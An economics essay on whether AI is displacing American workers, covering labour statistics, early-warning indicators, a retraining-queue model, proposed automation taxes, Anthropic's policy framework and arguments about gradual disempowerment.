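McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, brought together 18 months of the company's research in a July 2026 essay. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. Newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, although hiring of young people in those jobs had softened. McCrory didn't expect AI to noticeably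 raise unemployment within a year.

McCrory's employer sells AI and has an interest in reassuring people, but his conclusion is in tension with what its chief executive has predicted. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so an unemployment rate near 4% doesn't refute his prediction yet. McCrory's explanation for the stable job market is that Claude doesn't handle every task in any occupation, and that complex work still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes. This depends on the abilities of current models, and he conceded that recursive self-improvement could change the situation.

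Other researchers have found little evidence of job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, who tracked the mix of occupations across the economy and found unremarkable changes. Noah Smith, an economics writer, points out in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that employment rates for people aged 20–24 and 25–54 are about where they were before ChatGPT. He also cites a study that found companies adopting AI hired more than others in their industry. That doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be quicker to adopt it.

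### Call centres

If AI is replacing people anywhere, customer service is a likely place. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official figures in which the number of American customer service representatives fell about 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. The decline began in 2024, while AI was spreading.

Contact centres in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, added more than 60,000 jobs in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026), which cites the industry's association.

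These numbers could simply mean that work moved abroad. In 2025 alone, the Philippines gained more than half as many jobs as the roughly 106,000 that the United States lost. AI may even have helped the work move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when software removes language barriers. A fall in call-centre employment worldwide would be better evidence of automation, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila leaves the world total unchanged.

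The Philippine growth may not last either. The association for the country's wider outsourcing industry once projected 2.5 million workers by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. The low end of that range is below the 2025 level of 1.9 million.

The American fall of about 4% since 2023 is also slow for this industry. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that American contact centres lose 30% to 45% of their staff every year. An employer with that much turnover can shrink by 2% a year without dismissing anyone.

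### Why national figures lag

A firm that needs fewer people will often start by not replacing those who leave, which produces no layoffs and no claims for unemployment benefit. The people it would have hired may take other work, stay in education or stop looking. The official unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it misses anyone who has given up. A graduate who has never had a job also has no previous occupation to report, so researchers can't tell what kind of work they were unable to get.

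The figures for November 2026 show several of these difficulties. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 86,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. The labour force had shrunk by 178,000 people. If all of them had kept looking for work without success, the rate would have been about 4.1%, so one month's departures hide very little joblessness, though several years of them could hide much more.

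The job count is also provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics removed 78,000 jobs from its totals for September and October in the same release, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported. The revision lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), so anyone relying on the first estimate would have greatly overestimated that month's growth.

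According to the revised figures, job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November, which would once have been a bad sign. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that this pace is probably enough to keep unemployment steady now that net immigration is close to zero. Global News reported that other economists found the November report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators (*U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026).

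Even good employment data would not establish why jobs were lost. Finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output has grown, which looks like automation, but Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also attributes the losses to companies correcting for excessive hiring during the pandemic.

### What an early warning would need

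An early-warning indicator should therefore be a monthly measure of hiring by age and occupation. The official household survey is too small for this because it includes few people in narrow groups such as 23-year-old accountants. The closest match is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the ADP results every month on the theory that the most susceptible groups show where the wider economy is heading. But it relies on data from one company's clients, so a government would want to check it against tax or unemployment-insurance records before acting.

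It would also need a settled definition of exposure. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *We are driving in the fog* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, had compared five measures of exposure. Slok found that they disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures of what AI could do were higher than measures of what people use it for. An official could therefore change the reading considerably by choosing a different measure.

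The pandemic shows how such an indicator could raise a false alarm. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, because office workers could work from home. By November 2022 it had fallen back by the same amount. If a government had set an alarm for a relative decline of 10 points from the latest peak, the alarm would have gone off before ChatGPT was released.

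Measuring the decline from the pre-pandemic level would have avoided that mistake. With the same 10-point limit, the alarm would have gone off by July 2025 at the latest, when the shortfall was already 15%. This method is more reliable but slower, and economists still dispute the cause of the change it would have detected.

Checking an indicator often also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an indicator gives a false alarm in 2% of months, and the errors are independent, it has a 70% chance of giving at least one within five years. Waiting for two bad months in a row would help less than one might think, because a pandemic or a rise in interest rates distorts the data for many months.

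An indicator based on the gap between exposed and other workers can also miss job losses. If AI became good enough to reduce hiring in nearly every occupation, employment would fall in both groups and the gap might hardly change. The indicator should be paired with a measure of total employment, even though that measure lags.

A false alarm matters less if it leads to a response that is easy to reverse, such as a review or extra money for job centres. A restriction on the use of AI might be harder to undo.

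### "We Must Act Now"

The statement "We Must Act Now" bases its warning on what AI may do, not on job losses that have already happened. It says AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks, but also predicts major gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this transformation and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

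Brynjolfsson organised the statement with the researchers Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Its more than 200 original signatories, announced on 13 July 2026, included 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributes the breadth of support to the statement's vagueness.

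The statement names no policy, agency or budget. It doesn't say whether guardrails would bind frontier developers, what evidence would show that guardrails were unnecessary, or how anyone would steer AI towards complementing people. The organisers made the case for hurrying more clearly in their own comments. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may allow only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

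Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, told Guggenheim in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026) that he thinks AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

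John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on X that policymakers were being urged to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". On the Cato Institute's podcast, he argued that every earlier technology that raised productivity had destroyed some jobs and created more, and that unemployment was close to 4%. He said governments could react to any problems as they occurred. He also complained that the signatories had skipped the usual first step in economics of identifying a market failure that regulation could fix.

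He is right about the national totals, and ordinary turnover supports his case. By his recollection, about 2.5 million Americans lose a job every month, or 30 million a year. Acemoglu's 10% would be about 17 million people over a decade, or 1.7 million a year, which would add roughly 6% to the job losses the economy already absorbs. (People whose whole occupation is shrinking will presumably find it harder to get similar work.) But such a small increase also means that Acemoglu's forecast could come true without an obvious break in the statistics.

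Reacting to problems as they occur is harder than Cochrane suggests. The first version of the ADP study came out 33 months after ChatGPT, and a year later the researchers still couldn't say how much of the decline AI had caused. If AI changes the labour market over decades, such a delay does little harm. If it does so in a few years, as Korinek expects, a very large shock would at least be obvious, as the pandemic was. Reacting in time is harder if AI closes off one group's careers within a few years but barely changes total unemployment.

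Cochrane partly blamed young people's job troubles on degrees that prepare graduates badly for work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results fit this only in part. Adjusting for education halves the gap, but young workers exposed to AI also fell behind in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

The evidence supports him better on job protection. He argued that employers hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss. If AI's main effect so far is that firms hire fewer beginners, a law that made dismissal more expensive would probably make matters worse for the people it was meant to help.

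Acemoglu does identify a market failure. In his model with Lensman, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. None of the employment studies tests whether this is happening. Employment data also cannot settle Cochrane's further suspicion that AI companies favor regulation because it keeps out competitors.

Several critics objected most to the word "steer". Henderson, another free-market economist, accepted the statement's first two points but thought that steering sounded like government control. Smith considers steering practically impossible because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would replace human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher salaries. The ADP results support Smith. Claude is the same product whether a firm uses it to replace a junior employee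 or to help a senior one, so it is hard to see how a developer could redesign it to help senior employees without replacing junior ones.

Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, declined to sign the open letter and rewrote its ending in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He calls for the same research, but replaces steering with building the ability to respond quickly. His version fits the evidence better than the original, because there is little harm to correct yet and harm is slow to detect. His approach works only if governments use the time to improve their statistics and their systems for paying people.

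Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, would delay even that until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He gives a good example of how easily people could blame AI for a problem with other causes. More than a million young people in Britain are out of work and education, which he attributes to higher payroll taxes, minimum wages and sickness benefits. But clear evidence of widespread harm is the last to appear in labour statistics, so under his rule a government would begin to build a support system only after many of the people who needed it had lost their jobs.

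## The speed of displacement and the labour measures to prepare in advance

How much a government loses by waiting for clear evidence depends partly on how fast people lose their jobs. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, isolates the effect of speed by comparing two economies that end up with the same amount of automation, one of which gets there more than three times as fast. (Eduardo Levy Yeyati is an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank.)

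### The queue for retraining

Businesses in the model adopt AI along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again towards the end. The share of eventual adoption reached so far, a, grows at the rate κa(1 − a), where κ sets the speed. Both economies start with a at 10%. Adoption takes 14.6 years to get from 10% to 90% when κ is 0.3, and 4.4 years when κ is 1.

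AI eventually does 35% of the work in both economies. A tenth of that shift has already happened, so another 31.5% of the workforce will lose their jobs. The share displaced each year is 0.35κa(1 − a), which is largest when a is one half. Annual displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce after about seven years in the slow economy, and at 8.75% after about two years in the fast one.

Displaced workers then have to retrain or otherwise prepare for different work, and the system that helps them can handle only so many people a year. If U people are in the queue and the yearly capacity is Z, the number who finish each year is

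Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)).

When the queue is short, people take about nine and a half months on average, a figure that comes from American training records. When it is long, the number who finish approaches Z, and each additional person mostly makes everyone else wait longer. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce, equal to the slow economy's peak displacement. The formula then gives:

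| People in the queue (% of workforce) | People who finish each year (% of workforce) | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 years |

In both economies, 28% of workers lose their jobs while adoption rises from 10% to 90%. In that period, the slow economy can retrain up to 38% of the workforce, but the fast one can retrain at most 12%.

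People in the retraining queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force with some support, such as disability insurance or an early pension. Some take it because it is worth more to them than staying. Fast adoption makes staying less attractive because retraining takes longer and those who finish enter the growing occupations all at once, which lowers wages there for a while.

Levy Yeyati set the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good in the slow economy, matching a rate he calculated from a 2024 American survey. He based how readily people leave when their prospects worsen on research into unemployment benefits, in which ten extra weeks of benefits lowered the monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%. With these settings, the model predicts that 26% of displaced workers leave in the fast economy. Exits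 rise from 2.5% to 8.2% of the whole workforce, which in the United States would be nearly 10 million more people.

### When speed pays for itself

Fast adoption also brings the productivity gain from AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how much AI would have to raise labour productivity in total, between now and full adoption, for the earlier gain to make up for the extra exits and waiting. For market output, the break-even gain is 12.0%. About 8.1 points of this make up for the lost earnings of people who leave, and 3.8 for the time people spend in the queue.

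The break-even gain for welfare is only 7.2%, because people place some value on time outside work. Levy Yeyati puts that value at 58% of the lost earnings, a figure from an experiment with job applicants. If it were 30%, the break-even gain would be 9.5%.

He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's effect on productivity: 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest justifies the fast path on welfare grounds, and none justifies it on market output. The upper two estimates rest on a 2024 OECD paper, so they are probably too low for the AI of late 2026. Someone who expects a gain of 20% should prefer the fast path if the rest of the model is right. But that person will probably also expect AI to do more than 35% of the work, and at 45% the welfare threshold rises to 9.9%.

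Doubling retraining capacity would lower the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4% without delaying the technology, but the extra capacity would have to be in place early. If capacity instead grows by 5% a year from the start, the threshold falls only to 6.5%, because displacement in the fast economy peaks after about two years, when that growth has added only about 12%.

### The cost to others in the queue

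Each person who joins the queue slows it down for others. In the slow economy, one more person displaced at the peak costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. That person loses 1.22 years, and other people in the queue lose the remaining 1.29 years, or about $95,000 at the average wage in Levy Yeyati's data. If the same person lost their job five years later, others would lose 0.46 years. Discounting at 4% a year accounts for less than a third of this fall, so most of it comes from the queue easing.

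An employer that fully compensated the people it dismissed would still not bear the effect on everybody else, so it would sometimes automate at the peak when society would be better off if it waited. This is the best argument from the model for interfering with the pace of automation. It is weaker where retraining is plentiful, since doubling retraining capacity reduces the effect on others from 1.29 years to 0.31.

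Nobody has measured Z, which is the main problem with these numbers. Levy Yeyati treats Z as a scenario and assumes the shape of the queue formula instead of estimating it. In the United States, 2.6% of the workforce is about 4.5 million people a year. The federal programme whose records he uses trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people who lose a job find another without formal training. If Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year, as Cochrane recalled, the labour market may be able to absorb far more than 4.5 million people. But it could absorb far fewer if AI removes whole occupations, because people couldn't go back to similar work.

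The main scenario also assumes a high level of displacement. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, mentions a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will temporarily displace just over 9% of American workers during a ten-year transition. On the same S-shaped curve, displacement would peak at about 1.1% of the workforce a year. That is less than half the capacity in the main scenario, so the queue would stay short.

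Levy Yeyati's model makes other simplifications, which bias its results in different directions. It gives no extra weight to losses that fall on people who have already lost their jobs, which understates the case for slowing down. It assumes that years spent waiting don't shorten the career still ahead, which overstates the loss when someone leaves after a long wait. It also leaves out young people whom employers never hire, who account for most of the harm visible so far.

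### Temporary taxes on automation

Economists have worked out several versions of a tax to slow the adoption of automation. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) studied routine American jobs, such as data entry, from 1985. People left those jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year, and automation lowered their incomes by 12% by 2000. Automation can therefore make everyone richer in the long run and still hurt some workers for much of their careers. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a 7.5–10% tax on the technology from 1985 to 1995, gradually reduced after that, would have eliminated these workers' losses.

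*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to slow automation even if a government doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers expect to earn more once they have found new careers, but they can't borrow enough against those earnings to get through the years in between. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The paper's optimal tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the half-life of the transition to automation from 16 years to 22.

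Under this tax, workers in automated occupations gain 0.80% in welfare, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the overall gain at 4% in the working-paper version, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to how the model is built.

In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) argue for a robot tax to protect people who chose a routine occupation before robots became cheap and can't change it now. The tax should end once those people have retired, because younger workers choose their occupations knowing that robots are coming. The government would find it hard to keep to this plan, because at every later date it would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then doing routine work.

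*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) starts from measurements of how robots affect wages at different income levels. It uses a robot tax to narrow wage gaps, which helps when an income tax can't treat people with different skills differently. An early draft put the tax at between 3.78% and 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) gives the published range as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

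| Paper | Whom or what the tax is for | Rate | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers who are slow to leave automated jobs | 7.5–10% for a decade, then declining | Down to 1% after 35 years at the earliest |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers who can't borrow | 5%, rising to 7% | After about 25 years |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Workers who can't change occupation | 7%, 3% and 1% in successive decades | After 30 years |
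| Costinot and Werning | Narrower wage gaps | 1–3.7% | No date, but it may fall as robots spread |

All four results support a tax only if the government cannot identify the people who lost out and pay them without much waste. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the average automated worker would need about $20,000 in payments to gain as much as from the tax. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposed assistance programme for displaced workers that would start at around $700 million a year, enough to pay 35,000 people that amount. In Levy Yeyati's slow economy, scaled to the United States, 4.5 million people a year lose their jobs at the peak, and paying each of them $20,000 would cost $90 billion a year.

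These taxes fall on the use of automation, which is different from slowing its invention. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower technological progress would bring no gain, even without a tax, and Costinot and Werning consider progress "always welcome". A small tax on use reduces output only slightly, because firms give up only the automation that was barely worth using. Slower progress makes all automation less productive than it could have been. Job displacement is therefore a much better reason for measures aimed at employers and workers than for limits on training new models, which would need some other justification.

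A small tax might do little to slow AI, however. Suppose the price of an AI system that can do a particular job halves every year. With a 10% tax, the system would become cheaper than a worker about seven weeks later than it would without the tax. If the price fell by only 5% a year, the delay would be almost two years. The estimates in the table describe automation that took decades, so a government that wanted to slow a four-year transition might need a much higher tax or a direct limit.

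Two models make a stronger case for intervention. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), dismissed workers spend less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. With ten firms, the one that automates bears only a tenth of this loss, so a tax should charge it for the rest. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) considers the cost of rebuilding teams that firms have broken up. A government should support rebuilding if many teams remain, preserve the remaining teams if the number is intermediate, and let automation continue if few remain. A measure to protect jobs can therefore come too late to be worthwhile.

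*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the optimal robot tax is zero in its main case. But it compares only long-run outcomes, so it leaves out the transition, when a robot tax is optimal in most of the other models.

### Lost output and work moving abroad

The most obvious drawback of slowing adoption is that it delays the benefits for everyone. Compared with the fast economy, Levy Yeyati's slow economy loses the equivalent of about six years of the full productivity gain. If AI eventually makes workers 10% more productive, the loss is roughly 60% of one year's output, before discounting and excluding transition costs. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) makes a similar argument about robots and cites a German study that links them to higher GDP per person.

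A tax or limit in one country could also push work abroad. If an American company can't cheaply automate its customer service, it may buy the service from a foreign firm that can. The American workers would still lose their jobs, and the country would also lose the profits and tax revenue. The four tax estimates leave out this effect because each applies the tax within one economy. How much work would leave is uncertain, but customer service and programming can move more easily than nursing.

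American states have so far slowed automation mainly in occupations that are hard to relocate. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that in 2025 Illinois barred the use of AI to replace community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states require human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. These laws, often passed to protect customers, cover few of the office jobs most exposed to AI. New York legislators have gone further with bills that would tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies.

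### Anthropic's three tiers

Most proposals to help displaced workers don't try to slow AI adoption. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) recommends different measures for different levels of American unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, training grants, better job matching, easier entry to licensed occupations |
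| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for the hardest-hit industries, payments for people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Benefits that move towards the same amount for everyone, more public jobs in work such as care and teaching, and possibly a basic income, public investment funds and taxes on AI use |

Anthropic has a financial interest in which measures governments adopt. The government would pay for most of the measures, and few would reduce the company's sales. Taxes on AI use appear only in the highest tier, among ideas that Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate. In its 2025 list of proposals, taxes on computing and on the text that models generate appeared under moderate job losses. That list collected outsiders' ideas and didn't commit the company to them, but Anthropic benefits if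 the taxes come later.

The company says it is willing to pay its fair share and has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, according to the summary that accompanies Amodei's essay. Windfall Trust points out that the company hasn't promised the public any of its shares, and that such a promise would show whether its commitment is credible.

If disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, roughly at the second tier, Anthropic "would support government regulations and incentives at the firm level" to slow the pace of displacement. The rules would have to apply to all firms, since any firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. This is reasonable, though it also means that Anthropic doesn't offer to slow down by itself to protect jobs.

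The larger problem is timing. If everybody in Levy Yeyati's queue counts as unemployed, on top of today's 4% or so, his fast economy reaches 10% unemployment after a little more than a year and a half. Displacement peaks about half a year later, so a government that started writing rules at 10% would be too late for the worst of it. In his slow economy, unemployment peaks at roughly 8%, so the second tier never begins, even though almost a third of workers eventually lose their jobs. These figures are rough, but they suggest that legislators would have to pass any brake on automation in advance and set it to take effect when unemployment is still well below 10%.

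### What has to start before the harm is visible

The case for starting early is clearest for investment accounts, because they need years to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes $1,629 after ten years but only $1,103 after two. The federal government already seeds accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers exposed to displacement first, let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies as well as the index funds they are now limited to.

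The accounts would be too small to live on even if the government started them early. An account that pays out $5,000 a year at a 4% return must hold $125,000, and giving that much to 200 million working-age adults would cost $25 trillion. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts won't cushion job losses in the near term. They might become valuable if AI shares rose enormously, but the government would be giving people a risky investment instead of a dependable income.

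Payment systems also take years to improve, and governments will need them in almost any scenario. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that couldn't handle the number of claims. These states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic wants governments to replace these systems now, spend more on official statistics, require AI companies to report how customers use their products, and set up a small unit to watch for early signs of disruption.

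Wage insurance can start later than the accounts, but it must be in place when people lose their jobs. It temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. A scheme that replaced half the difference would pay $10,000 a year to someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one. This should shorten the queue by giving people a reason to accept work sooner. American research suggests that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, but Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

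Levy Yeyati's model makes early retraining capacity look very valuable, but government retraining has a mixed record, and places on courses that don't lead to jobs add nothing to Z. Anthropic prefers short programmes run with particular employers, which have raised participants' incomes. Tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms. If demand for human work fell permanently, the credits would also tie people's incomes to jobs that were disappearing. In that case, Anthropic expects to phase out some of the measures in the first two tiers.

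Governments can wait until job losses begin before lengthening unemployment benefits. The research that Levy Yeyati drew on suggests that longer benefits keep some people from giving up their search for work, with little effect on how quickly people find jobs.

### Triggers that come late

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, at which a rule or support measure takes effect. The United States has used triggers since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme, which pays for additional weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can take effect late and at different times in different states, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. An automatic measure loses most of its advantage if legislators must pass a new law in every recession.

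A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would set a national standard for unemployment benefits. They could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). This trigger comes earlier than Anthropic's second tier, but unemployment would still have to more than double from its November level of 4%, with about 7.7 million more people out of work.

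Such a trigger is less reliable when people stop looking for work, because the unemployment rate no longer counts them. Suppose a labour force has 100 people, with four unemployed. If seven more lose their jobs and keep looking, unemployment is 11%. If the job market is so bad that three of the seven give up, unemployment is 8 out of 97, or 8.2%, and the longer benefits never start.

Windfall Trust makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's framework and suggests that hiring and labour-force participation might be better measures. Anthropic also wants governments to watch participation, wages and the labour share, but it makes unemployment the main trigger. Under this trigger, young people who have trouble finding a first job would get payments only once unemployment reached about 10%, although they show the clearest signs of harm today.

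A low trigger is safer for benefits, because few people will claim extra weeks of benefits if it takes effect by mistake when few are out of work. A limit on automation should have a stricter trigger. A government could also avoid having to prove that AI caused each dismissal by strengthening the safety net for people who lose a job for any reason, as the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends.

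Other proposals have no trigger. A Brookings report, which received funding from the Ford Foundation, the James Irvine Foundation and Omidyar Network, recommends working on four kinds of policy at once. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" encourage employers to use AI in ways that help workers, "buffers" replace lost income, and "shifts" change the role of work itself, for example through a shorter week. Under this approach, a government could act at 4% unemployment rather than only prepare, but Brookings doesn't specify how strong each measure should be or when to end it.

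Senator Mark Kelly's September 2026 bill differs from Anthropic's plan mainly in who pays. It would tax the industry to fund training and a stronger safety net through an "AI Horizon Fund", according to supporters' statements in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining, so that the system also gives workers more influence over how employers use AI.

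## When concentrated economic control becomes hard to reverse

Kelly's tax on the AI industry, like any measure to slow automation, needs a government that is able and willing to impose it. Some researchers think that widespread job displacement would gradually make governments less able and willing to do so. If they are right, waiting for clear evidence also lowers the chance that later intervention will work.

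Their argument has four steps:

1. AI does more of the work, so income moves from wages to capital.
2. Governments collect less of their money from workers and need fewer people to staff offices, courts and armies.
3. Strikes, protests and eventually votes lose force, because less depends on the people behind them.
4. The owners of AI use their wealth to influence the law, including any law that would have shared that wealth.

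American statistics already show income shifting away from wages, though AI is probably not the main cause. AI companies have also begun to spend heavily on politics. The evidence for the rest of the argument comes mostly from history and from countries that depend on oil revenue.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument most fully. People deliberately help keep the economy and the state working in their interest by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that neither can function without people. A government that ruins its workforce loses tax revenue, and one that attacks its own population needs soldiers willing to do it. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

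People can lose power without anyone seizing it. A company that insists on human decisions where AI decides faster and better will lose business, and a country that does the same will fall behind its rivals. People could stay prosperous for a long time while controlling less and less, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

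Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of human influence effectively irreversible because economic and political power feed each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying for laws that let them replace more. The usual remedy is for the state to correct the market, but this works only if the state still answers to the public.

How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose influence for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption. That assumption is doubtful, because mass unemployment might lead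 to riots, a financial crisis or a government elected to shut data centres, and any of these could interrupt AI development before people had lost much power.

### The fall in the labour share

American workers received 52.8% of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, by a separate Commerce Department measure, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two percentages can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business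 Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Most of this decline is too old for AI to have caused it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that labor's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent improvement in productivity also predates AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

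The loss is large whatever caused it. If labor's share were still 60% and output were the same, workers would earn nearly 14% more. Few of them have enough investments to make up the difference. The bottom half of Americans own about 1% of stock-market wealth, according to Gioino (2026) in *AI will make the ‘tech bro’ class even richer*.

But the decline is also mild evidence against the later steps of the argument. Workers' share of business income has fallen by at least seven percentage points since 2001, and American voters can still remove their government. Losing a few more points would probably not change that. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a labour share that approaches zero, and no modern economy has come close to that.

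### Taxes and the comparison with oil states

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. (These rates are invented.)

| Labour share | Revenue (% of national income) | Part of revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26 | 69% |
| 50% | 25 | 60% |
| 30% | 23 | 39% |
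| 10% | 21 | 14% |

If the labour share fell from 60% to 10% while AI doubled the size of the economy, the government's revenue in this example would rise by more than 60%. The government could afford to be generous to its people, but it would no longer lose much revenue if they did badly.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares dependence on AI revenue to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools, because it needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same incentives. They expect the effect to be stronger because AI doesn't run out and can also replace the people who run the state.

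Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's.

Norway fits awkwardly with Drago and Laine's argument, as they acknowledge. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains a democracy. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already quite democratic did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns against expecting other countries to copy Norway, which had a stable democracy and a competent, fairly honest civil service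 before it found oil.

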